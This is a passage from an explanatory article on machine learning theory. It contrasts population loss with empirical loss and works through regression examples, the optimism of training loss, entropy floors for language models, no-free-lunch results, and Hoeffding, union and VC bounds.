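# Population loss and empirical loss in machine learning

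## What the two losses are

The population loss of a model is its average loss over the whole probability distribution that its data come from. The empirical loss is its average loss over the examples collected from that distribution. People who build models care about the population loss because they want a model to work on new inputs, but they can compute only the empirical loss, which training reduces. Much of learning theory concerns the gap between the two losses, as do common practices such as testing a model on examples held out from training.

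### Definitions

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as w. A straight line through the origin has one parameter, its slope, while a large language model has billions. An example, written z, is one piece of data, such as a photograph with its label or a passage of text. A loss function takes a model and an example and returns a number, loss(w, z), which is large when the model does badly on that example. If the model predicts a quantity, the loss is usually the squared difference between the prediction and the true value. If it predicts a category or a word, the loss is usually minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer.

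An average over data that nobody has seen yet only makes sense if the data come from somewhere definite. The theory therefore assumes a fixed probability distribution D, the data distribution, and it usually assumes as well that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each one is a draw from D without regard to the others. Real data strain both assumptions. Two paragraphs from the same web page are hardly independent. Granting them, the two losses are

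L(w) = E[loss(w, z)], for z drawn from D,

L_n(w) = (1/n) × [loss(w, z₁) + loss(w, z₂) + … + loss(w, zₙ)],

where E stands for the expected value, the average that weights each possible example by its probability. Other names for L are population risk, true risk and expected risk. L_n also goes by the name of empirical risk, and when the n examples are the ones used for training it is the training loss. Simeone and Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, describe the population loss as the "ideal target" of training and the training loss as an estimate of it. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) defines the population loss in two equivalent ways, as an integral over the data distribution and as the limit of the empirical average when the number of examples grows without end. The law of large numbers makes these agree: for any one w,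 L_n(w) settles down to L(w) as n increases. For a finite n it generally has not got there.

Both losses are functions of w. With two parameters, the graph of each is a surface with hills and valleys, whose height is the loss. Researchers call this surface the loss landscape, and they use the same name when there are billions of parameters and nobody can draw it. Gradient descent, the standard method of training, computes the slope at the current w, takes a small step downhill and repeats. Researchers train large models with stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a few examples at a time. Ideally, training would descend the surface of L. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) presents its main results about the shape of that surface, but it calls L "a theoretical quantity" because in practice the learner does not know the target function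 and has only a finite number of samples from it.

The vocabulary of risk goes back to the Soviet mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. In *In hindsight*, Bottou (2013) identifies a 1968 note in the proceedings of the USSR Academy of Sciences as their first paper laying out the foundations of statistical learning theory. In *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (1991), Vapnik states the goal as minimising the risk. The distribution is unknown, so the learner minimises the empirical risk instead, which is the principle of empirical risk minimisation. Least squares and maximum likelihood are both cases of it, so it covers fitting straight lines and most language model training. Vapnik presented the principle as an assumption that the w with the lowest empirical risk will have a true risk close to the lowest possible. He tied the soundness of that assumption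 to uniform convergence, which means that the two risks are close for every model in the class at once.

### A worked example

Let x be a standard normal variable (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), and let y = 2x plus independent, normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The model predicts y as wx, so it has a single parameter, and the loss is the squared error. The error on one example is

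wx − y = (w − 2)x − noise.

Square this and take the expected value. The square of x averages 1, the square of the noise averages 1, and the cross term averages zero because x and the noise are independent. What remains is

L(w) = (w − 2)² + 1.

This is a parabola with a minimum of 1 at w = 2. No slope gives a lower loss, because x doesn't help predict the noise.

Now suppose that someone who knows none of this collects three examples (x, y): (1, 3), (−1, −1) and (2, 3). The squared errors of the model are (w − 3)², (1 − w)² and (2w − 3)². Adding them and dividing by three gives

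L_n(w) = (19 − 20w + 6w²)/3,

which is also a parabola, but a different one. Its lowest point is at w = 5/3, with height 7/9, or 0.778. The population loss of that same slope is (5/3 − 2)² + 1 = 1.111.

| Slope w | Empirical loss L_n(w) | Population loss L(w) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.333 | 5.000 |
| 1 | 1.667 | 2.000 |
| 5/3 | 0.778 | 1.111 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 4.333 | 2.000 |

The empirical loss is higher than the population loss at some slopes and lower at others. With small enough steps, gradient descent on the three examples ends at w = 5/3 wherever it starts. Even if it starts at w = 2, the best slope, it moves away, because the gradient of the empirical loss there is 4/3.

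The generalisation gap is a model's population loss minus its empirical loss, which for the trained slope in this table is 1.111 − 0.778 = 0.333. The excess population loss is the trained model's population loss minus that of the best model in the class, which is 1.111 − 1 = 0.111. People confuse the two, partly because the terms are unsettled. Simeone and Romano use "generalization error" for the gap, and other writers use it for the population loss itself.

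The gap and the excess population loss can also differ greatly. If someone ignores the data and always predicts zero, they have chosen w = 0 in advance, so the gap is zero on average over samples, but the excess population loss is 4. Conversely, a flexible model that reproduces every noisy training answer exactly has zero training loss. Its gap therefore equals its population loss, which is at least 1 in this problem, even if its predictions on new inputs are nearly as good as possible. The size of the gap alone therefore does not show whether a model is good. The person with the three examples can compute the 0.778 but neither the gap nor the excess population loss.

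### Why the minimised training loss reads low

If we choose the slope w before looking at any data, the loss on each example drawn from D has expected value L(w). The average of n such losses, L_n(w), has the same expected value, so it is an unbiased estimate of L(w). It can still be imprecise. Over repeated samples of three examples, the empirical loss at w = 2 averages 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.82, so its value of exactly 1.000 in the table is a coincidence. With 10,000 examples, the standard deviation would be 0.014.

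The argument does not hold for the trained slope, because that slope depends on the sample. The noise in the three examples was +1, +1 and −1. Lowering the slope from 2 to 5/3 fits some of that noise, which reduces the empirical loss from 1.000 to 0.778. A fresh example has its own noise, so for that example the shift of 1/3 is an error.

This holds in general, and the proof takes a few lines. Let ŵ be the w that minimises L_n on a given sample, and let v be any parameter setting fixed in advance.

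1. On every sample, min L_n ≤ L_n(v), since a minimum is no higher than any other value.
2. Average over all samples. The right-hand side becomes L(v), because v is fixed and the estimate is unbiased. So E[min L_n] ≤ L(v).
3. This is true for every v, including the best one. So E[min L_n] ≤ min L.
4. On every sample ŵ is some parameter setting or other, so min L ≤ L(ŵ). Averaging gives min L ≤ E[L(ŵ)].

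Together:

E[min L_n] ≤ min L ≤ E[L(ŵ)].

On average, the training loss is lower than the population loss of the best model in the class, and the trained model's population loss is higher. For the regression problem, the left side is exactly (n − 1)/n and the right side is 1 + 1/(n − 2). With three examples that gives 0.667 ≤ 1 ≤ 2, so the sample above was fairly lucky. With a hundred it gives 0.990 ≤ 1 ≤ 1.010. The inequality is about averages, so a single sample with unusually large noise can have a minimum training loss above 1. The same bias occurs in operations research, where planners optimise against a sample of possible scenarios. *The impact of sampling methods on bias and variance* (2012) describes the resulting estimate of cost as "optimistically biased".

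How large is the bias? Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, prove a lower bound on the expected gap. At the best parameter setting w* the population surface is flat, but the empirical surface is tilted by chance. Let σ² be the average squared length of a single example's gradient at w*; the gradient of L_n there then has an average squared length of σ²/n. If the curvature of L_n is at most β, one step downhill from w* lowers the empirical loss by at least the squared length of its gradient divided by 2β. The expected gap is therefore at least

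σ²/(2βn) − ε,

where ε is the average amount by which training stops short of the lowest empirical loss. The three examples illustrate the step. The empirical surface has slope 4/3 and curvature 4 at w = 2, so the drop is (4/3)²/8 = 0.222, precisely the difference between 1.000 and 0.778. The other 0.111 of the gap is the excess population loss.

For a model trained on billions of documents, the bound is close to zero, and it is vacuous if training stops early enough for ε to exceed the first term. The gap can still become very large when a model sees few texts many times. Ke and colleagues collected 111 Wikipedia passages on events more recent than GPT-Neo-1.3B, a language model from 2021. They trained the model on 56 of the passages for 16 epochs, or passes through the training set, and held out the other 55. Before training, the average losses on the two groups differed by 0.040, which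 was due to chance, since the model had trained on neither. The difference was 0.939 after 8 epochs and 2.625 after 16. The loss on the held-out passages stayed fairly steady at first and then rose, so late in the run further training made the model worse at new text. The training algorithm can have a similar effect. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) reports that L-BFGS-GSS can reach much lower training losses than stochastic gradient descent and end in solutions that generalise poorly.

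### The floor under a language model's loss

In the regression problem, the lowest possible population loss was easy to see: it was 1, because the set-up specified the noise. Text also has a lowest possible population loss, but nobody knows its value.

A language model reads a context and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Write p for the true probabilities of the next token in a given context and q for the model's. The expected loss in that context is the cross-entropy, the sum over tokens of p × (−log q). Since −log q = −log p + log(p/q), the sum splits in two:

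cross-entropy = Σ p × (−log p) + Σ p × log(p/q).

The left-hand sum is the entropy of the next token. It depends on the text alone and measures how unpredictable the continuation is to someone who knows the true probabilities. The right-hand sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution to the model. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. Suppose that after some context one word follows with probability 0.75 and another with 0.25, and the model gives each 0.5. With natural logarithms, the cross-entropy is 0.693, of which 0.562 is entropy and 0.131 is divergence. Averaging over contexts shows that population loss is the sum of an irreducible part, the entropy, and a reducible part, the expected divergence. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) starts from this decomposition.

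Training can proceed without knowing how the total divides. The entropy does not depend on w, so, as *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) points out, the parameters that minimise the cross-entropy are exactly those that minimise the divergence. Anyone who wants to know how far a model is from perfect prediction does need the division, and a measured loss supplies only the total. (The divergence is also not quite the excess population loss. It measures the distance to the truth, and the best model in the class may itself fall short of that.)

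The available estimates of the floor are extrapolations. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted curves to the losses of models of increasing size on web text from August 2026 to estimate where the losses would level off. Their central estimate is 0.317 nats per byte (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms), with a range from 0.260 to 0.334. The largest models in one of the families they tested, with 9.7 billion parameters, had an average loss of 0.446. A better model could remove 0.113 of that loss if the top of the range is right, or 0.186 if the bottom is. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call this uncertainty the most important limitation of their results.

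The floor also depends on how much context the reader has. Claude Shannon, who introduced entropy as a measure of information, had people guess the next letter of English texts and thought that the entropy per character levelled off after about 100 characters of context. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) repeated the experiment with four language models in *Large language models and the entropy of English*. A model's average loss gives only an upper bound on the entropy, and on ordinary web text this bound was still falling slowly at around 10,000 characters. On poetry, it did seem to level off. The web results are compatible with an old conjecture that the entropy per character goes to zero as the context grows, though the decline is much slower than the short-range data had suggested.

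Badger and Neligeorge (2025), in *Know Your Limits*, consider it computationally infeasible to estimate the entropy of language accurately with today's standard language models, and propose a different architecture that estimates it token by token. They want these estimates because the entropy is a floor for the population loss but not for the training loss, which can fall below it when a model fits accidents of the sample. In the regression problem, for example, the training loss was 0.778, below the floor of 1. In their experiments, models trained only down to the estimated entropy of each token generalised better than models trained without regard to it.

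## Why a sample cannot reveal the population loss

In the regression problem, the person with three examples could compute the training loss of 0.778 but not the population loss of 1.111. A faster computer would not have helped, because the obstacle is a lack of information. The argument has three premises:

1. The learner knows the distribution D only through the n examples in the sample.
2. More than one distribution could have produced those examples.
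3. Some of those distributions give the same model different population losses.

A computation that takes only the model and the sample returns the same answer whichever of these distributions is the true one. The correct answers differ, so the computation is wrong for at least one distribution. Adding randomness to the computation doesn't help, because the randomness carries no information about D.

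Almost any sample could have come from more than one distribution. Suppose we alter a distribution D slightly, so that each example comes from D with probability 1 − ε and from some other source with probability ε. All n examples then come from D with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is close to 1 when ε is much smaller than 1/n. The alteration still changes the population loss of almost any model. One exception is a language model that gives each of 50,000 tokens the same probability. This model is useless, but its loss is log 50,000, about 10.82, on every text, so we can know its population loss without a sample.

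This argument concerns the exact value of L(w). For most purposes a close estimate is enough, and the law of large numbers guarantees one as the sample grows. The best accuracy we can get from n examples depends on how much the population loss can vary among distributions that we cannot distinguish using n examples.

### A rare event

Suppose a model has loss 0 on ordinary examples and loss 1,000 on one rare event. Distribution A never produces the event, and distribution B produces it with probability 0.001. The model's population loss is 0 under A and 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 under B. A sample of 1,000 examples from B misses the event with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. More than a third of such samples therefore give 1,000 losses of 0, as every sample of that size from A does.

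With 2,995 draws, the chance of missing the event falls below 5%. But under another distribution, the event could be ten times rarer and its loss ten times as large. The population loss would still be 1, and 2,995 draws would miss the event with probability 0.74. The table shows how this pattern continues for samples of 1,000 draws.

| Probability of the event | Loss on the event | Population loss | Population loss if no example can cost more than 1 | Chance that 1,000 draws miss the event |
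|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.00004 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.37 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.90 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.999 |

Bahadur and Savage turned this construction into a theorem in 1956, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a proof. Suppose a procedure takes n draws and returns a range that contains the true mean with probability at least 95%, for every distribution with a finite mean on an unbounded set of values. Let μ be the mean of one such distribution, and let y be any number above μ. We can mix in a distant value with a tiny probability ε, choosing the value so that the mean becomes exactly y. The range must then contain y with probability at least 95%. But n draws from the mixture include the distant value with probability at most nε, and otherwise they look like draws from the original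 distribution. So under the original distribution, the range must contain y with probability at least 95% − nε. Since ε can be as small as we like, this probability is at least 95%. This holds for every y above μ, so the range has infinite length on average.

Bertanha and Moreira (2016), in *Impossible Inference in Econometrics*, state the underlying fact in terms of total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. For any number m and any distribution under consideration, there are distributions with mean m that are arbitrarily close to it in total variation. They advise practitioners to restrict the class of distributions or test a narrower hypothesis.

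Most losses cannot be negative, which lets a sample show that a model's population loss is high, but showing that it is low still requires a further assumption. The part of the proof that pushes the mean upwards still works, so no sample can support a finite upper limit on L(w) that is valid for every distribution. A lower limit is possible because, by Markov's inequality, the average of n non-negative losses exceeds 20 times its expected value at most 5% of the time. One can therefore be 95% confident that L(w) is at least L_n(w)/20. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) also relies on non-negativity as the one restriction that makes its finite-sample tests possible.

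If the loss is capped at 1, the population losses under A and B become 0 and 0.001. The person who sees 1,000 zeros still cannot tell the distributions apart, but confusing them changes the answer by only 0.001. In general, if the loss always lies between 0 and 1, a model's population losses under two distributions differ by at most the total variation distance between the distributions. A model therefore has nearly the same population loss under distributions that are hard to distinguish.

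This is why a known finite range escapes the theorem, as *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) explains. An inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding supplies the interval. For a model fixed before anyone draws the sample, with losses between 0 and 1, L(w) lies within

√(log(2/α) / (2n))

of L_n(w) with probability at least 1 − α. For 95% confidence that is 0.043 with 1,000 examples and 0.0043 with 100,000. The interval is valid for every distribution on that range and wider than necessary for many of them. If all 1,000 losses are zero, for instance, a direct calculation does much better: had more than 0.3% of examples carried any loss, at least 95% of samples would have contained one, so L(w) is at most 0.003 with 95% confidence.

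The width grows in proportion to the cap. If losses can reach 1,000, the same 1,000 zeros give an upper limit of 3, which rules out neither A nor B. The cap must also be known in advance, because the losses a sample missed can be larger than any it contains. Zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, is capped at 1. The squared error and the log loss have no cap. A designer can cap a language model's log loss by spreading 1% of its probability evenly over all 50,000 tokens, which keeps the loss on each token to at most log 5,000,000, about 15.4. Capping a loss after the fact hides the size of rare failures, which matters to someone worried about them in deployment. In the example, it counts a loss of 1,000 as a loss of 1.

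### No free lunch

Hoeffding's interval applies to one model chosen in advance. A learner has to choose the model, which means predicting labels for inputs outside the sample. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, show that if there are N possible inputs and k possible labels, and the learner has seen the labels of n distinct inputs, then k^(N−n) functions agree with everything seen. At any unseen input, each of the k labels is correct under the same number of these functions.

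One example uses functions from the numbers 0 to 18 to themselves. The learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. These observations fit both the obvious guess, f(x) = x, which sends 0 to 0, and the remainder of x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) after division by 19, which sends 0 to 9. In all, 19¹⁶ functions fit, about 288 quintillion, and they are split equally among the 19 possible values of f(0).

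David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem extends this kind of counting to learning algorithms. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give a precise statement. The inputs come from a finite or countable set, with any distribution, and the labels are 0 or 1. The off-training-set risk is the probability that the trained classifier mislabels a new example whose input is not in the training set. For each input, let the probability of label 1 be an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Then, for every learning algorithm A and every sample size that leaves some inputs unseen,

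E[off-training-set risk of A] = 1/2,

where the expected value covers both the random label probabilities and the random sample. No algorithm does better or worse than guessing.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate a simpler version with eight kinds of oatmeal bowl, each hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. Suppose a learner has tasted six of them and must predict whether the other two are tasty. There are four possible combinations of answers. Any pair of predictions has both right for one combination, one right for two, and neither right for one, so its average error over the four combinations is 1/2, however the learner arrived at it.

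The choice of loss matters here. If the labels are coin flips and the loss is the squared error, predicting 1/2 everywhere gives an average loss of 0.25, while guessing 0 or 1 gives 0.5. In a 1995 working paper, Wolpert noted that losses like this one make it possible to distinguish between algorithms without assumptions about the target. Leaving out the inputs already seen, which the population loss includes, usually matters less. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, the expected risks with and without those inputs differ by less than about one in a million when there are 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations are equally likely, and there are fewer than a million examples.

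The theorem is compatible with guarantees like Hoeffding's, although they seem to conflict. Consider 1,000 classifiers and a million examples. Whatever the distribution, choosing the classifier with the lowest training error gives an expected population loss within 0.002 of the best of the 1,000, and choosing the one with the highest training error comes equally close to the worst. Yet the theorem gives both procedures an average risk of 1/2. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that these results can all hold if the best and worst classifiers both have risks close to 1/2 on average. Under the uniform average, then, the training error is a good estimate of the population loss, but that loss is close to what random guessing would give for every available classifier.

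Wolpert went further in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), concluding that a low training error, a large sample and a class of models with little flexibility do not together make a low off-training-set error probable. His later chapter, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), explains why. The usual guarantees hold the true labelling fixed and give the probability that a random sample is misleading. A learner has one sample and does not know the labelling, so it needs the probability that the error is high given that sample. Calculating this requires a prior distribution over labellings.

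Most critics have attacked the uniform average. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real tasks are nothing like uniformly random draws. The Kolmogorov complexity of a data set is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. At most a fraction 2^(1−k) of random bit strings have a program at least k bits shorter than the string, so random strings almost never compress by even 100 bits. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress labels. The better a network predicts the labels, the shorter the code they need, though the total length also includes the compressed network. The method compressed the labels of most of the tabular data sets they tried and of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small labelled photographs, which let them reject the hypothesis of uniformly random labels with extremely high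 confidence.

Later work has relaxed other assumptions. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) considers unevenly spread inputs instead of evenly spread ones. The number of examples sufficient for its guarantee depends on the inputs' Rényi entropy, which measures how spread out they are, and can be far smaller than the number of possible inputs. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, recommends flexible models with a soft preference for simple solutions, which suits compressible data.

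Wolpert accepts that real problems may follow a non-uniform distribution, and he does not advocate the uniform one. But he says that non-uniformity alone does not favour any particular algorithm, so one has to argue that the real distribution suits the algorithm one uses. He gives the same reply to attempts to derive a preference for simplicity from the theory of short programs, such as Lattimore and Hutter's *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011). He says these attempts assume a prior that favours short programs and then find that this prior favours some algorithms. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the burden of proof lies on Wolpert, since averaging uniformly amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They still accept the weaker result that for every algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm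 does well. This result does not need an average.

Past success does not logically guarantee success on the next task. Ebtekar and colleagues apply their count to whole tasks instead of single inputs and find that the tasks already solved give no reason to expect one possible next task over another. They favour short programs too, but measure length relative to the information a learner already has. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that "the world is simple" probably explains little, because simplicity depends on the language used to describe the world. It suggests that how people classify things and assemble data sets is part of the explanation.

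The compression results are strong evidence against random labels, but only for someone who gave orderly labels some chance beforehand. A learner who was certain of the uniform distribution would still expect coin flips at unseen inputs, however orderly the labels so far. Hardly anyone believes that about labelled photographs. Still, the learner rules out the strange labellings by relying on a belief about the world held before seeing the sample. That belief makes some population losses far more plausible than others without making any of them certain.

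### Three kinds of access

Access to the population loss could mean knowing the exact height of the surface L at every w, or it could mean getting a noisy measurement of the height or slope at one chosen w. The argument from indistinguishable distributions rules out only exact knowledge of the surface.

In the regression problem, the slope w = 0 can be chosen without any data. Its losses on the three examples are 9, 1 and 9, while its population loss is 5. The derivative of the loss with respect to w is 2x(wx − y), which at w = 0 equals −6, −2 and −12 on the three examples, while the derivative of the population loss is −4. None of these six numbers equals the corresponding population value, but each is an unbiased estimate of it, so over many draws from D the losses average 5 and the derivatives average −4. The derivatives are unbiased because, under mild conditions, the derivative of an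 average is the average of the derivatives. Held-out evaluation uses fresh examples to estimate the population loss, and training on fresh examples uses them to estimate its derivative. Examples that helped to choose w, such as the three used to fit the trained slope, no longer give unbiased estimates at that w.

An unbiased measurement can still be very inaccurate. Under distribution B, a single draw gives a loss of 0 with probability 0.999 and a loss of 1,000 otherwise. The mean of a draw is 1, which is the population loss, but the standard deviation is 31.6 and no single draw is close to 1.

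### Where the population loss can be computed

The argument does not apply when D is known, which is why the regression problem had an exact formula for L. *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (2024) makes a similar point about nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts by averaging the answers of the most similar training examples. If the data distribution is known, one can derive a formula for the algorithm's risk, averaged over the training sets it might receive.

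Researchers often build synthetic tasks so that they know the data distribution D and can compute the population loss L from it. When L has no formula, they can approximate it by numerical integration. If a small network has a single normally distributed input and a smooth target, a weighted sum over a few dozen well-chosen inputs can give L to many decimal places. Random draws are much slower, since each further decimal place takes about a hundred times as many draws. But a grid with ten points for each input needs 10²⁰ points when there are twenty inputs, so for larger problems researchers use random draws even though they know D completely.

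When a population is finite, a researcher can compute the population loss exactly, without calculus. In addition modulo 97, for example, a model sees two numbers from 0 to 96 and must give the remainder of their sum after division by 97. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 input pairs. If D gives them equal probability, the researcher can run the model on every pair and take the average. A model that gets 94 pairs wrong has a population error of exactly 94/9,409, or just under 1%. Listing the pairs is also much more efficient than sampling until every pair has appeared, which would take about 91,500 independent random draws on average.

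The researcher can do this because she knows the rule and the full list of inputs. For a learner that knows nothing about addition and has seen 9,408 of the answers, 97 functions still fit, one for each possible answer to the last pair. Checking every input also soon becomes impractical. Forty yes-or-no features give about 1.1 trillion possible inputs, and nobody can list all possible photographs or web pages.

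Simulators fall in between. A physics engine or a game can generate as many fresh examples as computing resources allow, so the error of an estimated population loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of draws, provided the variance is finite. But there is usually no formula for L, and even a very long run can miss a rare event. Knowledge of the simulator can sometimes solve this problem. Someone who knows that it triggers the rare event of distribution B with probability 0.001 can force the event once, run an ordinary case once and weight the two losses: 0.001 × 1,000 + 0.999 × 0 = 1. These two runs give the exact population loss, whereas 1,000 random draws have a 37% chance of giving an estimate of zero.

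## From one model to the whole loss landscape

Training compares a great many parameter settings, so it needs guarantees that cover all of them at once. Those guarantees build on a simpler one for a single model, whose parameters w someone fixed before drawing the sample. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality for such a model is

P(|L_n(w) − L(w)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to α and solving for t gives the interval from the previous section. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the empirical loss is within about 0.014 of the population loss. *Mathematical Introduction to Deep Learning* (2023) proves a more general version of the inequality, in which each term of the sum can have its own range.

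The exponential comes from applying Markov's inequality to exp(s × the sum of the n deviations), where s is any positive number. If the average loss exceeds its mean by t or more, this quantity is at least exp(snt). The probability of that is therefore at most the quantity's expected value divided by exp(snt). Because the examples are independent, the expected value is a product of n factors, and Hoeffding showed that each factor is at most exp(s²/8). The probability is therefore at most exp(ns²/8 − snt), which is smallest at s = 4t, where it equals exp(−2nt²). Deviations below the mean have the same bound, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2 in front.

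The 0.014 does not depend on the size of the model. It is the same for a network with a billion parameters as for a straight line, as long as nobody used the sample to choose the model's parameters.

### Many models at once

Hoeffding's inequality implies that for each model, at least 95% of samples give an accurate empirical loss. The remaining samples can differ from model to model, so a given sample may be misleading for some model, and training tends to find that model. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) describes uniform convergence as reordering the statement, from "for every model, with high probability the two losses are close" to "with high probability, for every model, the two losses are close".

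Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares the problem to choosing an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. With enough poor archers, one will probably hit the bullseye by luck. Suppose a million classifiers label inputs by independent coin flips, so that each has a population error of 1/2. A particular classifier has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of labelling all 20 of 20 examples correctly, but the chance that at least one of the million does so is 61%.

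For a finite class of N models, the remedy is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The chance that any of the N empirical losses is off by t or more is at most 2N exp(−2nt²), so with probability at least 1 − α all of them are within

√(log(2N/α) / (2n))

of the corresponding population losses. The number of models enters only through its logarithm, which makes the first few million models cheap. The table gives the width for 10,000 examples and 95% confidence.

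| Class of models | Number of models N | Width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed model | 1 | 0.014 |
| A thousand models | 1,000 | 0.023 |
| A million models | 1,000,000 | 0.030 |
| One 32-bit parameter | 2³² | 0.036 |
| 100 such parameters | 2^3,200 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 such parameters | 2^32,000 | 1.05 |
| A million such parameters | 2^32,000,000 | 33.3 |

A loss between 0 and 1 cannot be off by more than 1, so the bounds in the last two rows are useless. For a million parameters, the width falls below 1 only with more than 11 million examples, and reaching 0.1 takes about 1.1 billion. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) warns that union bounds are likely to give very poor estimates for large finite classes. One reason is that the bound adds the failure probabilities of different models as if no sample could mislead two of them. Two networks that differ in the last bit of one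 parameter behave almost identically, so nearly the same samples mislead both. Seldin also notes that the richness of the class matters rather than the number of models, which can overstate it.

When uniform convergence does hold, it justifies minimising the training loss. Suppose the two losses differ by at most ε for every model in the class. Let ŵ minimise the empirical loss and w* the population loss. Then

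L(ŵ) ≤ L_n(ŵ) + ε ≤ L_n(w*) + ε ≤ L(w*) + 2ε.

The trained model's excess population loss is therefore at most 2ε, and this holds however the search for ŵ used the sample.

### The Vapnik–Chervonenkis bound

A class with real-valued parameters contains infinitely many models, so the union bound does not apply directly. For classifiers with two labels, Vapnik and Chervonenkis avoided this problem by counting the different ways the class can label a sample, rather than the classifiers themselves. Two classifiers that give every example in a sample the same label have the same empirical loss on it, so they count as one for that sample.

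A class shatters a set of points if its classifiers can produce every possible labelling of them. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension V is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Straight lines in the plane can split the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but they cannot split any four points in all sixteen ways, so V = 3. A class with V = 3 can produce at most 166,751 of the roughly 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible labellings of 100 points. Once the number of points n exceeds V, the maximum number of labellings grows no faster than a power of n.

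The population loss still depends on points outside the sample. The proof replaces it with the loss on an imaginary second sample of the same size. If a classifier's training loss is far from its population loss, it is probably also far from its loss on the second sample, and that comparison involves only 2n points. A union bound over the labellings of those points finishes the argument. In the form that *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) uses, the result is that with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class satisfies

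L(w) ≤ L_n(w) + √((8/n) × [V log(2en/V) + log(4/δ)]).

A linear classifier with ten inputs has V = 11. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.28, while the one-sided Hoeffding inequality gives 0.012 for a single fixed classifier. With a million examples, the added term falls to 0.034. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* describes the bound as intentionally conservative in small samples.

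A finite VC dimension is also necessary, because if a class can shatter sets of every size, no rate of convergence holds for all distributions. The number of parameters is not a reliable guide to the VC dimension. The classifiers that label a number x by the sign of sin(wx) have one parameter and an infinite VC dimension, because a high enough frequency can fit any labelling of suitably spaced points. (Storing w in 32 bits makes the class finite, which gives the width of 0.036 in the table.) In ordinary neural networks, the VC dimension grows at least roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so the bound is vacuous when there are more weights than examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) notes that uniform convergence bounds can be valid but numerically loose for models that interpolate.

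### Close in height, different in shape

Even a tight uniform bound covers only the height of the surface. Gradient descent follows the slope, and two surfaces of nearly equal height can have very different slopes. Compare

w² and w² + 0.01 sin(1000w).

The functions w² and w² + 0.01 sin(1000w) never differ by more than 0.01. The first has a single minimum, at w = 0. The second has about 1,590 local minima, because its slope, 2w + 10 cos(1000w), keeps changing sign while w is between −5 and 5.

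The guarantee about the minimiser still holds, since the lowest point of the wavy curve is less than 0.002 from zero. But gradient descent with very small steps will not reach that point from most starting points. If it starts at w = 3, it stops in the nearest dip, less than 0.007 away, at a height of about 9. If it starts at w = 10, it gets no further than about w = 5, where the height is 25.

Sampling can produce this kind of surface. Let each example z be a standard normal number, and let loss(w, z) = w² + z sin(1000w). Since z averages zero, the population loss is w². The empirical loss is w² plus the sample average of z times sin(1000w), and with 10,000 examples that average is typically about 0.01 in size. This added term creates many local minima that the population loss doesn't have, which researchers call spurious. A million examples still typically leave around 160 of them. If the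 sample average of z is below two millionths in absolute value, the curvature is positive everywhere and there is only one minimum. The average typically becomes that small at about 250 billion examples.

### Convergence of slopes and curvatures

*The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses* (Mei, Bai and Montanari, 2017) gives conditions under which the population and empirical loss surfaces have similar shapes. It compares their gradients and Hessians. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the surface along a set of perpendicular directions. The surface bends upwards in directions with positive eigenvalues and downwards in directions with negative ones.

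Let p be the number of parameters, and restrict w to a ball of some fixed radius. Mei and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the gradients of L_n and L differ by at most

τ √(C p log n / n)

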